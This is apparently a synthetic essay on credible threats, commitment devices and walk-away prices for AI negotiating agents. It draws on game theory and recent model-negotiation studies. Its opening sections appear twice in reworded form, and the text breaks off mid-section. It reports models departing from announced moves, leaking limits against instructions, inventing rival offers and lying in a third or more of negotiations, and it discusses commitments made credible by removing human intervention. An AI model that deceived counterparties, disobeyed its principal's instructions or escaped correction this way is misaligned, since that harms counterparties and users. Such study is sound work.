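# When AI Agents May Make Credible Threats for the People They Represent

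## What makes a threat credible, and what an agent adds

A threat is a statement that one will do something unwelcome to another party unless that party complies. Threats are routine in commerce and security. A buyer says it will go elsewhere, a company warns a late payer that it will sue, and a state promises to answer an attack. Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have tried to explain why people believe some threats and ignore others. The question now also arises for people who deploy AI agents, which are programs that can bargain, buy, file claims or guard computer systems on their behalf. They must decide how firm an agent may be, and in particular whether it may commit itself to a response that would hurt its own user if carried out.

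### A supplier and a customer

Suppose a supplier has promised delivery by a certain date, and the promise is worth 50 to the customer. A better-paying order turns up, and the supplier would gain 30 by breaking the promise to serve it. The customer has one possible response, which is to cancel the rest of its orders. That would cost the supplier 40, and it would cost the customer 5, because the next-best source is slightly worse. Counting from the case in which the supplier delivers as promised, the outcomes are:

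| | Supplier | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Promise kept | 0 | 0 |
| Promise broken, customer does nothing | +30 | −50 |
| Promise broken, customer cancels | −10 | −55 |

Once the supplier has broken the promise, the customer has lost 50 whatever it does next, and cancelling would raise the loss to 55. A customer who is free to choose therefore doesn't cancel. The supplier can predict this, so it breaks the promise and gains 30. Suppose instead that something binds the customer to cancel after a breach, and the supplier knows it. The supplier would then lose 10 by breaking the promise, so it delivers. The customer loses nothing, not even the 5 from cancelling, because it never has to cancel.

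The threat can work even if the supplier isn't certain that the customer will cancel. If the supplier puts the chance of cancellation at p, it expects 30 − 40p from a breach, which is a loss once p is above three quarters. But the commitment to cancel has to be conditional. If the customer were bound to cancel whatever the supplier did, the supplier would lose 40 by keeping its promise and 10 by breaking it, so it would break it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) made the same point about a deterrence game with this structure in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He wrote that moving first is not enough, and that the threatening side has to commit to one response if the other side complies and a different one if it does not.

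This example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. If the customer has a purchasing agent handle the matter, the customer is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, and the supplier is the *counterparty*. "Break the promise and we cancel" is the *threat*. The threat is *credible* if the supplier has good reason to believe that the customer or its agent would carry it out.

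The next-best source is the customer's *outside option*, the best it can get without this deal (negotiation teachers call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). That source is 5 worse than the supplier at today's price, so the customer would accept a price rise of up to 5. Its *walk-away price*, or reservation price, is therefore today's price plus 5. Suppose the supplier asks for 3 more, the agent refuses, and the supplier thinks the agent is bluffing and won't withdraw the increase. The orders lapse, leaving the customer 2 worse off than if it had paid and the supplier 40 worse off than if it had left the price alone. The failure of a deal that would have left both sides better off is called a *breakdown*.

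Suppose a broken promise would lead the customer to expect more broken promises, lowering the value of its remaining orders by 10, with the other numbers unchanged. Leaving after a breach would then beat staying by 5, so the customer would want to carry out the same warning to the supplier when the moment came. This is a *self-enforcing threat*. With the original numbers it was a *binding threat*, one the principal would prefer to drop when the time came to carry it out, and which is credible only because something prevents the principal from doing so.

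Schelling drew much the same distinction. A firm that threatens to cut its price if a competitor does is only communicating its own incentives. A driver who threatens to bump a car that does not yield has no incentive to do it, before or after the other car fails to yield, and only wants the other driver to believe the threat and give way. In a later chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling gave a military example. Nobody needed persuading that American troops would defend California, but Frenchmen did doubt that they would defend France.

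An agent needs no special design to deliver a self-enforcing threat, because it only has to report accurately what its principal would do. A binding threat needs a *commitment device*, which is anything that prevents the principal from changing its mind, such as a contract, a deposit, a reputation, a fixed instruction, or a program. The customer might leave 10 with a third party who keeps it if the customer fails to cancel after a breach. Cancelling would then cost the customer 5, and relenting would cost 10. Schelling's example was a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet, with $5,000 at stake, that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it. Schelling also saw that the seller could get around this by offering the holder of the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. The supplier could likewise pay the third party to release the customer. A small payment could be enough,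 since the third party gets nothing if the customer cancels, and the supplier would pay up to 40 to prevent cancellation.

### Intending what one will not want to do

Without a deposit, the customer would have to rely on simply resolving to cancel, and Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, showed why that is hard. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention. The money arrives in the morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind once you have it. Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But you know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, and it is hard to see how anyone who knows this can intend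 to drink. Kavka concluded that reasons for acting constrain intentions, much as evidence constrains beliefs. A binding threat has the same structure with a condition added, and Kavka came to the puzzle from earlier work on deterrence. The customer has every reason to intend to cancel if the supplier breaks its promise, but will have no reason to go through with it if that happens.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that drinking the toxin is rational as part of a plan to intend to drink and then do so, because the plan leaves you a million dollars richer and sick for a day, which is better than never forming the intention. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (Levy 2009) sets out this argument in detail and rejects it, because a reason to form the intention does not become a reason to drink. By the afternoon, the only thing drinking can affect is whether you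 suffer. That seems right to me as a description of most people, but the customer can get around the problem with outside help. Kavka's contract forbids such help, for example a legal agreement to give away all your money if you fail to drink, but no such rule applies in commerce. The customer would need outside help anyway, since the supplier has no brain scanner and cannot see what the customer privately intends.

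## What makes a threat credible, and what an agent adds

A threat is a statement that one will do something unwelcome to another party unless that party complies. Threats are routine in commerce and security. A buyer says it will go elsewhere, a company warns a late payer that it will sue, and a state promises to answer an attack. Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have tried to explain why people believe some threats and ignore others. AI agents, meaning programs that can bargain, buy, file claims or guard computer systems for the people who deploy them, raise a new practical question. Whoever deploys such an agent must decide how firm it may be, and in particular whether it may commit to a response that would hurt its own user if carried out.

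### A supplier and a customer

Suppose a supplier has promised delivery by a certain date, and the promise is worth 50 to the customer. A better-paying order turns up, and the supplier would gain 30 by breaking the promise to serve it. The customer has one possible response, which is to cancel the rest of its orders. That would cost the supplier 40, and it would cost the customer 5, because the next-best source is slightly worse. Counting from the case in which the supplier delivers as promised, the outcomes are:

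| | Supplier | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Promise kept | 0 | 0 |
| Promise broken, customer does nothing | +30 | −50 |
| Promise broken, customer cancels | −10 | −55 |

Once the supplier has broken the promise, the customer can't recover the 50 it has lost, and cancelling would raise the loss to 55. A customer who is free to choose therefore doesn't cancel. The supplier can predict this, so it breaks the promise and gains 30. Now suppose something binds the customer to cancel after a breach, and the supplier knows it. Breaking the promise would leave the supplier 10 worse off, so it delivers. The customer avoids the loss of 50 and, because it never has to cancel, the further loss of 5.

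The supplier doesn't have to be certain that the customer will cancel. If it puts the chance of cancellation at p, it expects 30 − 40p from a breach, which is a loss once p is above three quarters. The customer's commitment does have to be conditional, though. If the customer were bound to cancel whatever the supplier did, the supplier would lose 40 by keeping its promise and only 10 by breaking it, so it would break it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described a deterrence game with this structure and likewise argued that moving first is not enough, because the threatening side has to commit to one response if the other side complies and a different one if it does not.

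In this example, if the customer hands the matter to a purchasing agent, the customer is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, and the supplier is the *counterparty*. "Break the promise and we cancel" is the *threat*. It is *credible* if the supplier has good reason to believe that the customer or its agent would carry it out.

The customer's *outside option* is the best it can get without this deal (negotiation teachers call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). Here, that is buying from the next-best source, which is 5 worse for the customer than the supplier at today's price. The customer would therefore accept a price rise of up to 5, so its *walk-away price*, or reservation price, is today's price plus 5. Suppose the supplier asks for 3 more, the agent refuses, and the supplier thinks the agent is bluffing and holds firm, so the orders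 lapse. The customer ends up 2 worse off than if it had paid the increase, and the supplier 40 worse off than if it had left the price alone. This is a *breakdown*, the failure of a deal that would have left both sides better off.

The example changes if a broken promise would lead the customer to expect more of them, lowering the value of its remaining orders by 10. After a breach, leaving would then be worth 5 more to the customer than staying. The warning to the supplier is the same, but the customer would now want to carry it out after a breach, which makes it a *self-enforcing threat*. With the original numbers it was a *binding threat*, one that the principal would prefer to drop after a breach and that is credible only because something prevents the principal from doing so.

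Schelling drew much the same distinction. A firm that threatens to cut its price if a competitor does is only communicating its incentives. A driver who threatens to bump a car that does not yield has no incentive to do it, before or after, and wants only the effect of the threat. Schelling's later work *The Art of Commitment* gives a military example in which nobody needed persuading that American troops would defend California, but some Frenchmen doubted that they would defend France.

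An agent needs no special design to deliver a self-enforcing threat, because it only has to report accurately what its principal would do. A binding threat needs a *commitment device*, which is something that prevents the principal from changing their mind, such as a contract, a deposit, a reputation, a fixed instruction or a program. The customer might leave 10 with a third party who keeps it if the customer fails to cancel after a breach. Cancelling would then cost the customer 5, and relenting would cost 10. Schelling's own example was a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet, with $5,000 at stake, that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it. Schelling also saw that the seller can offer the other party to the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. The supplier could likewise pay the third party to release the customer, and could do so cheaply, since the third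 party gets nothing if the customer cancels and the supplier would pay up to 40 to prevent the cancellation.

### Intending what one will not want to do

Without a deposit, the customer would have to rely on a resolution to cancel, and Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, showed why such a resolution is hard to form. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention. If you have it, you are paid in the morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you are then free to change your mind. The million dollars would easily outweigh a day's illness. But you know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, and it is hard to see how anyone who knows this can intend to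 drink. Kavka concluded that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe. A binding threat has the same structure, except that the intention is conditional. The customer has strong reason to intend to cancel if the supplier breaks its promise, but will have no reason to cancel once that has happened. Kavka had made similar points in an earlier article on deterrence.

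The philosopher David Gauthier argued that drinking the toxin is rational as part of a rational plan. Intending to drink and then drinking leaves you a million dollars richer and sick for a day, which is better than never forming the intention. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, set out this reply in detail and rejected it. By the afternoon the money is either in the bank or not, so drinking can only cause pain. The customer can sidestep the argument because commerce allows the outside help that Kavka's contract forbids, such as a legal agreement to give away all your money if you fail to drink. The customer would need such help anyway, because the supplier has no brain scanner and cannot see what the customer privately intends.

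### What software changes

A program can carry out a threat without forming an intention to do so. If it has an instruction to cancel when the goods have not arrived by the date, the cost of 5 doesn't affect whether that instruction runs unless somebody wrote the cost in. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, counts AI agents among the possible commitment devices, partly because they could act on more complex conditions than people manage to write into contracts.

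Ruling out second thoughts matters most just after a breach, when both sides would gain from dropping the threat. The supplier could offer the customer 10 to keep its orders in place, and accepting would leave the customer 15 better off. A supplier who foresees this deal discounts the threat from the start. Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment in carrying out a threat, and he counted instructions that an agent cannot change as a bargaining advantage in themselves. A short program may leave no room for judgment, whereas a human deputy always keeps some.

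The principal must also be unable to cancel the instruction. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that if a commitment relies on altering an agent's weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour) so that it will take some action, the user can still shut the agent down. They thought it more promising, in the short term, to connect agents to software such as smart contracts, which are programs that hold and release money automatically. *Multi-Agent Risks* adds that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate to machines but also removes the person who might have caught a mistake.

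Software can also be open to inspection. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. With such a program, the customer could show the supplier the line of code that cancels the orders. In practice this has been fragile. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament of such programs in which analysing an opponent's code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Owners can also change code after the inspection or show only part of it, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes. Large language models can't be read the way such programs can. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä expected advanced systems to be about as opaque to one another as human brains are. He also observed that simple automatic devices, which outsiders can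 understand, suit destructive threats better than complicated trade agreements.

One way around the opacity is to let the model handle the conversation and put the sanction in a short program that anyone can check. Language models can already write programs for such settings. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had them play by submitting programs and saw both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerge. More legibility could help or hurt the supplier. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a 2023 result that letting agents simulate one another can produce cooperation where distrust was the only obstacle, but can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

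### Three abilities a designer could remove

People who want agents not to make threats may have different restrictions in mind. A designer could stop an agent from stating a threat, being bound by it, or carrying it out.

A language model can say what it will do without being bound to do it. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of five agents played ten rounds of six different games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move, with no penalty for departing from the announcement. Claude Opus 4.6 never departed from its announcements in one game but did so 61.9% of the time in another. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. Where the rates were highest, the agents had nearly always described the departure in their private plans. The agents were announcing moves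 rather than making threats, and newer models have since come out, but a counterparty can't infer from a model's name that the model is bound by what it says.

It is also unclear whether a model's threats work better against other models when it has a record of keeping its word. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 77 of 285 conditional threats. Claude's actions matched its signals more closely than GPT-5.2's did, and opposing models considered such records when they reasoned about credibility. Yet opponents de-escalated at almost the same rate after each model's threats, 29% for Claude and 27% for GPT-5.2.

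Consider what each restriction would do to the customer. An agent that cannot state threats cannot warn the supplier even when the customer would honestly prefer to leave, so it loses the self-enforcing threats along with the binding ones. Any tie the customer has arranged goes to waste too, unless the supplier learns of it some other way. (Leskelä remarks on the Soviet Union's automatic system for nuclear retaliation, which its builders inexplicably hardly mentioned to outsiders.)

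An agent that cannot be bound may still warn the supplier, and may still cancel if the customer wants that when the time comes, so self-enforcing threats still work. With the original numbers, though, the warning is a bluff, and a supplier who knows how the agent works will break the promise and leave the customer 50 worse off. A design that never lets an agent bind itself to a costly response, whatever the purpose, is a *blanket incapacity*. It applies only to the agent, so the principal can still sign a contract or leave a deposit.

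Removing an agent's power to carry out a threat returns the decision to the principal. The agent has to ask before it cancels, and a customer who would get −55 from cancelling and −50 from not cancelling will say no, unless a deposit or something like it still holds the customer to the threat. Agents can also lack this power by accident. An agent that says it will act next week, when nothing will start it running then, has made what *Empty Commitments* (2026) classes as an empty commitment. The paper also lists the parts of a commitment, including the condition that releases the party who made it. That condition is critical for a binding threat, because after a breach both the supplier and the customer would use any release they had.

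### A working test of legitimacy

The device that protects the customer's delivery date would work equally well for an extortionist. *Multi-Agent Risks* gives the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective when the hacker can guarantee to restore the victim's data on payment. Human institutions block some of these uses. Leskelä notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract binding him to kill his hostages. A program has no such restriction built in, so someone has to add one.

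A threat is usable if the principal is entitled to do the threatened act, means to do it, and keeps it in proportion to a demand it is entitled to make. The customer's threat to cancel meets all three conditions, because the customer may buy from whomever it likes, has arranged to cancel, and is asking only for the delivery it was promised. A threat to wreck the supplier's computers would not be usable, because the customer has no right to do that. If the customer's purchasing manager threatened to cancel unless the supplier paid him privately, the act might be lawful, but the demand would not be. The law on improper threats makes related distinctions.

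Mistakes are a reason to use the smallest threat that works. Schelling observed that a threat large enough to succeed is never carried out, so its size is a fault only when it makes the threat hard to believe. But that assumes there are no errors. If the goods arrive but a faulty tracking record lists them as undelivered, a bound agent cancels anyway, and the supplier loses 40 and the customer 5 for nothing. Had the customer threatened a loss of 4,000, the supplier would lose 4,000. The smallest threat that works here is a loss a little above 30 if the supplier is sure the agent will act, and more if it has doubts.

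This is a working test, and people can reasonably dispute every part of it. Requiring the principal to mean the threat rules out bluffing, which many negotiators regard as fair play. The requirement also fits binding threats awkwardly, because a customer that commits itself in advance means the threat today but expects to regret it if it has to follow through. In that case, "meaning" the threat is most naturally read as having really arranged for the act to happen. Entitlement varies with the contract and the country. There is also no agreed measure of proportion. A loss of 40 is more than the supplier stood to gain and less than the customer stood to lose, and the test leaves open which of the two should set the limit.

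## Walking away when there is a better alternative

A threat to take one's business elsewhere normally passes this test, as long as the other offer really is better. The threat's monetary value is harder to determine. Economists have two answers, and a single sale shows how they differ.

### One bicycle and two predictions

A seller owns a bicycle worth 40 to her, so she would rather keep it than sell it for less. The bicycle is worth 100 to the buyer. A sale at any price in between leaves both better off, and together they gain 60. If they split the gain evenly, the price is 70 and each gains 30.

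Now a rival seller offers an equally good bicycle at a fixed price of 80. Buying that one is the buyer's outside option, and it would leave the buyer 20 better off. So the buyer's walk-away price with the first seller falls from 100 to 80.

One way to predict the new price is to start from each side's outside option, meaning what it would get without a deal. The mathematician John Nash published this bargaining model in 1950. If both sides care only about the money, each gets the value of its outside option plus half of what remains. The buyer would gain 20 by buying from the rival and the seller would gain nothing without a deal, so 40 of the original 60 remains to be shared. Each side gets 20 of that, which brings the buyer's total gain to 40 and the price to 60. If the rival charges 60 instead of 80, the buyer's outside option is worth 40, only 20 remains to be shared, and the price falls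 to 50.

The other prediction, the *outside option principle*, is that an alternative makes no difference unless it beats the deal the buyer would get anyway. Without a rival, the buyer expects to pay 70 and gain 30. The rival at 80 offers a gain of only 20, so the buyer would never go there and the price stays at 70. The rival at 60 offers a gain of 40. The first seller has to match that, so the price falls to 60, but she has no reason to go lower.

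| Rival's price | Buyer's gain from the rival | Price if the outside option is the starting point | Price under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 70 |
| 70 | 30 | 55 | 70 |
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

### Why the predictions differ

The principle comes from a model in which the two sides take turns making offers and each round of delay leaves them worse off. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives the general result. In the bicycle example, suppose each round of delay takes 5% off the value of a deal for both sides, and let G be the gain of whoever makes the offer. If the buyer refuses the seller's offer, the buyer makes the next one and gets G a round later, which is worth 0.95G now. The seller must therefore leave the buyer 0.95G and keeps the rest of the 60, so G = 60 − 0.95G, and G is about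 30.8. The price is 70.8 if the seller makes the first offer and 69.2 if the buyer does. As the delay between offers gets shorter, both prices approach 70.

Now suppose the buyer can leave after refusing an offer. Staying is worth about 29.2 to the buyer, and leaving is worth whatever the buyer would gain from the rival's offer. If the rival charges 80, leaving is worth 20, so the buyer would stay. The seller knows this and can ignore the rival. If the rival charges 60, leaving is worth 40, so the seller has to offer the buyer a deal worth 40.

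The starting-point method skips this step. It credits the buyer with the 20 as though a refusal led straight to the rival's shop. In the turn-taking model, a refusal leads to another round of haggling. A buyer who says "60, or I go to the other shop and pay 80" is threatening to give up a gain of 30 for a gain of 20. Binmore and colleagues write that an opponent can dismiss a threat as "mere bombast" unless carrying it out would benefit the person who made it.

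The starting-point method does fit talks that can collapse without anyone choosing to end them. Suppose delay costs nothing, but each refusal brings a 5% chance that the talks end for good and the buyer has to use the rival at 80. The same kind of arithmetic then gives a price of about 60.5 when the seller makes the first offer, and the price approaches 60 as the chance of collapse shrinks. The buyer never has to make a credible threat to leave, because the talks may collapse anyway and leave the buyer with the rival. An AI agent whose session may time out or connection may drop is partly in this position.

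The value of an alternative also depends on when a bargainer can leave. In the model above, the buyer can leave only after hearing an offer from the seller, so the seller always has a last chance to match the rival. Binmore and colleagues contrast this with Avner Shaked's work on fast markets where people close deals by telephone and can hang up as soon as the other side refuses. With the rival at 60, the buyer could offer the first seller 50, call the offer final, and hang up if the seller refuses. The buyer would lose nothing, because the most the seller would offer later is to match the 60 already available. Shaked found that such a game has several equilibria (patterns of play from which neither side gains by departing alone), and the seller believes the final offer in only some of them. Software agents that trade messages and can close the channel at any moment look more like telephone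 traders than people bargaining face to face, so the order of moves that a trading platform sets could change what an alternative is worth.

### How people bargain when one side can leave

Of the cases in the bicycle table, a rival at 80 could give an experiment the clearest test of the two predictions. The alternative is then worth something but less than the even split, so one method predicts a price of 60 and the other predicts no change.

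In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared two methods of predicting bargaining outcomes in the laboratory. The conventional method takes the outside options as the starting point, while in the turn-taking analysis an option matters only if the bargainer would actually go elsewhere. The turn-taking prediction performed well against the conventional one, which they thought economists had often applied naively.

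A later paper, *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993), varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance that talks would end and who moved first, in every combination. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and many outcomes were inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, when a change in conditions changed the prediction, behaviour moved in the predicted direction.

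People also tend to use a strong position less than they could. *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants earned their fallback payments rather than being given them, which might have made them more willing to insist on that much. About a quarter of the time, one side's fallback was worth more than half of the sum being divided, so an equal split would have left that side worse off than no deal. (The bicycle buyer is in the same position because of the rival at 60.) Participants still responded too weakly to their bargaining position.

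So the principle is a reasonable guide to which alternatives matter, but a poor one to the exact price. A buyer with a rival offer of 80 may still get a discount from a seller who hasn't thought it through. A buyer with a rival offer of 60 may meet a seller who insists on 70 because that seems fair, and should then walk away.

### What the agent needs in order to leave

The instruction to the buyer's agent is the same under both theories. It should get the best price it can from the first seller, and leave if her final price is above the rival's. The threat to leave is self-enforcing, so it needs no commitment device, and an agent with a blanket incapacity can make it as well as any other. (Refusing 65 when the only alternative costs 80 is another matter, and does call for a commitment.)

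The agent does need the right walk-away price. Suppose the best alternative costs 80. An agent that knows only that the bicycle is worth 100 to its user might pay 90, and the user loses 10. An agent relying on an old listing at 60 makes the opposite mistake. If the seller's final price is 65, the agent leaves, and the negotiation breaks down even though nobody made a threat in bad faith. The user then pays 80 elsewhere and is 15 worse off, and the seller loses a sale that would have gained her 25.

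The alternative is often uncertain. Suppose the rival's bicycle is priced at 60, but there is an even chance that it has already been sold, and the next one costs 80. Leaving then costs 70 on average, so a user who doesn't mind the risk should set the walk-away price at 70 and change it if they learn more. The agent must also be free to leave when the seller won't go below that price. A user who insists on having a bicycle by tonight, or a company that judges its agent by how many deals it closes, limits that freedom.

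### Sellers that gave their limit away

Researchers have tested whether language models can keep to a walk-away price, and the results have changed quickly. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the sale of a house listed at $240,000. The seller could accept no less than $225,000, the buyer could pay no more than $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each of four OpenAI models, with the same model on both sides, and compared them with earlier negotiations between people.

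The people settled at a median of $230,000, the exact middle of the bargaining range. The median for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini was $225,000, which left the seller no better off than with no sale. The medians for o4-mini and GPT-4.1-nano were $226,300 and $228,500. One reason for the lower prices was that sellers running three of the four models often disclosed their walk-away price early, against their instructions. The model sellers' offers also centred on lower figures, between $226,500 and $228,000, compared with $229,500 for human sellers. The buyer agents opened at $225,000 every time, the lowest price the seller could accept, and often got it. Shah and colleagues fault them for this, but it wasn't a bad result for their users.

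The researchers then changed the strength of each side's alternative and the time pressure it faced. They ran each model with and without background details about the house, giving eight comparisons between a strong seller and a weak one. The median price was identical in seven of them. In the eighth, o4-mini sold for $226,300 from the strong position and $235,000 from the weak one. The outside option principle could explain part of why strong sellers didn't get higher prices, since an alternative that doesn't beat the expected deal shouldn't move the price. But time pressure changed as well, and the more patient side gets more in the turn-taking model, so the price should still have moved.

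All four models were small even at the time, and OpenAI has since replaced them with newer ones. Tests on a wider range of models contradict Shah and colleagues' conclusion that better models did not negotiate better.

### Broken budgets and endless haggling

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Every model faced every other as both buyer and seller. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below wholesale. At the lowest budget, no deal could suit both sides, so the right response was to walk away.

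Across all budgets, the share of cases in which buyers exceeded their limit ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. GPT-3.5 did so in 6.25% of cases and o3, the best negotiator of the nine, in 2.73%. No buyer exceeded a budget set at or above the retail price, so the rates were higher for budgets below that price, where the limit mattered. Sellers made the equivalent mistake of selling below cost at rates from 0.31% for o4-mini to 7.91% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose to about 18.5% when the buyer's budget was lowest.

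Some buyer agents failed to walk away and kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until the talks hit the limit of 30 rounds. This happened most with weaker models on low budgets. It does the user little harm in a single purchase, but a user with a good alternative loses time while the agent haggles, and may lose the alternative too.

High budgets led to a different problem, with several buyers paying more than the retail price, often after the seller had asked for their budget and they had revealed it. They stayed within the amount they were told they could spend, but a budget is the most the user can afford, while the walk-away price depends on what the user could get elsewhere. A buyer with $120 to spend on something that shops sell for $100 should walk away at a little over $100, allowing for the trouble of going to the shop. Users who tell an agent only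 how much they can spend make this mistake more likely. The same study found that buyers with larger budgets generally bargained less hard, with discounts almost 9 percentage points smaller at the high end of the budget range than at the low end.

Newer models have since superseded all nine of these as well.

### Stronger models mostly hold the line

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Each contract set both a quantity and a payment, so an agent had to calculate whether it would make a profit. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the flagship models in none. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the checks that companies normally put around such agents, and they recommend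 automatic profit verification for the weaker models. A short program that rejects any contract worse than the outside option would be enough. It would apply that limit more reliably than the model, but it isn't a commitment device in the sense relevant here, because the user would never want it to accept a worse contract.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same discipline with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench, in which the counterparty's behaviour is fixed in advance. Thirteen models each played 1,800 price negotiations against a simulated buyer or seller. A third of these had no price that both sides could accept. Twelve of the models never closed a deal in those negotiations, and the other, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so in 0.17% of them, or about one in 600. Serious rule violations, which include proposing a price beyond one's own limit,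 occurred in at most 2.06% of negotiations. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had none. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

It is easier for an agent to avoid closing a bad deal than to recognise one and leave. Zhang and colleagues found that the models differed widely in how often they identified a hopeless negotiation and ended it instead of letting the rounds run out. The benchmark gave each agent its limit as a number and set the value of having no deal at zero, so it tested whether an agent obeys a walk-away price but not whether it could work one out from a rival's listing.

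Holding to the limit does not guarantee a good price either. GPT-4o-mini, the one older model in the group, had no violations, but it reached agreement in only 52.2% of the negotiations where a deal was possible and captured 19% of the available gain. A mechanical rule that moved each offer 30% of the remaining distance toward its limit captured 39%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, captured 69%, equivalent to buying at about 58 in the bicycle sale.

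The third recent test uses exercises from business school negotiation courses. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) started with 326 models and screened them, in part with a property sale where no deal was possible and the models had to walk away reliably. The final group had thirteen models, most of which respected their outside option in every agreement they made. The exceptions were Grok-3 at 98.0%, GPT-4.1 at 97.8%, Gemini-2.5-Flash at 97.5% and ERNIE-4.5 at 95.0%. These figures overstate how well language models in general do this, because the screening was meant to remove models that couldn't walk away. They still suggest that an agent can keep to its limit in a free conversation about several issues, and not only in a simple exchange of prices. The group included GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, which OpenAI and Google have also superseded.

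For a user choosing an agent today, the main risk is now that the agent's walk-away price will be wrong or missing. A current model will probably respect the price it has, and a simple check can catch the cases where it doesn't. But somebody still has to find the rival's price, make sure the offer is still open, and give the price to the agent.

### The rival who does not exist

An agent without a good alternative can pretend to have one. In the house sales that Shah and colleagues studied, o4-mini invented an alternative 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people. The models did it more often when they had less information about the house.

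A buyer who claims to have a rival offer at 60 when there is none is bluffing. The bluff fails the requirement that the principal mean the threat, because the buyer doesn't intend to buy elsewhere at 60 and couldn't anyway. A buyer can also bluff with a real alternative. A buyer with a rival offer at 80 who says "60 or I leave" is truthful about having another offer but misleads the seller about when they would leave.

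Suppose there is no rival seller and the bicycle buyer's agent invents one offering 60. If the seller believes the agent, she matches the price and the buyer saves 10. If she replies that the buyer should take the other bicycle, the agent can leave or back down. If it leaves, the buyer loses the gain of 30 from buying at 70, and the seller also loses 30. A bluff that the agent follows through on therefore benefits the buyer on average only if the seller is more than 75% likely to believe it. If the agent instead backs down and pays 70, the buyer is no worse off in this sale than without the bluff. That makes the bluff tempting, especially for an agent that will never meet the same seller again.

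There is modest evidence that lying helps a negotiator. *PieArena* used judge models to score transcripts for lies of every kind, not only invented rivals, without telling the judges which negotiator they were reading. Gemini-3-Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 about 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32%. When an agent's lie rate relative to its opponent's was one standard deviation higher, its share of the gains was about 1.9 percentage points larger. This correlation doesn't show that the lies caused the larger share. Grok-4 still negotiated competitively with a lie rate of about 11%.

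Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lying rate was 23.3% in negotiations over several issues and 50.4% in a price-only one, while o4-mini's was 6.4% and 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that in a pure price negotiation most of the arguments concern costs, urgency and quotes from elsewhere, which the other side can't check.

If sellers learn that agents invent rivals, they'll stop believing the real ones. A buyer with a genuine offer at 60 then gets no match from the first seller and buys from the rival for the same 60. The first seller loses the 20 she could have gained by matching the offer. Honest buyers also lose if switching is a nuisance or the rival's bicycle is slightly worse. An agent with a real offer can easily back it up by forwarding the rival's listing or a written quote with an expiry date. An agent without one can decline to discuss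 its alternatives, which gives the seller no false information and doesn't reveal that the buyer would have paid up to 100.

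## Sending a representative who cannot concede

A buyer with no better offer elsewhere can still say it will pay no more than 60 for a good it values at 100. If the seller holds out for 70, the buyer would rather pay than go without, so its stated limit is a binding threat. One commitment device that can back it up is a representative with no power to pay more.

### A buyer without the authority

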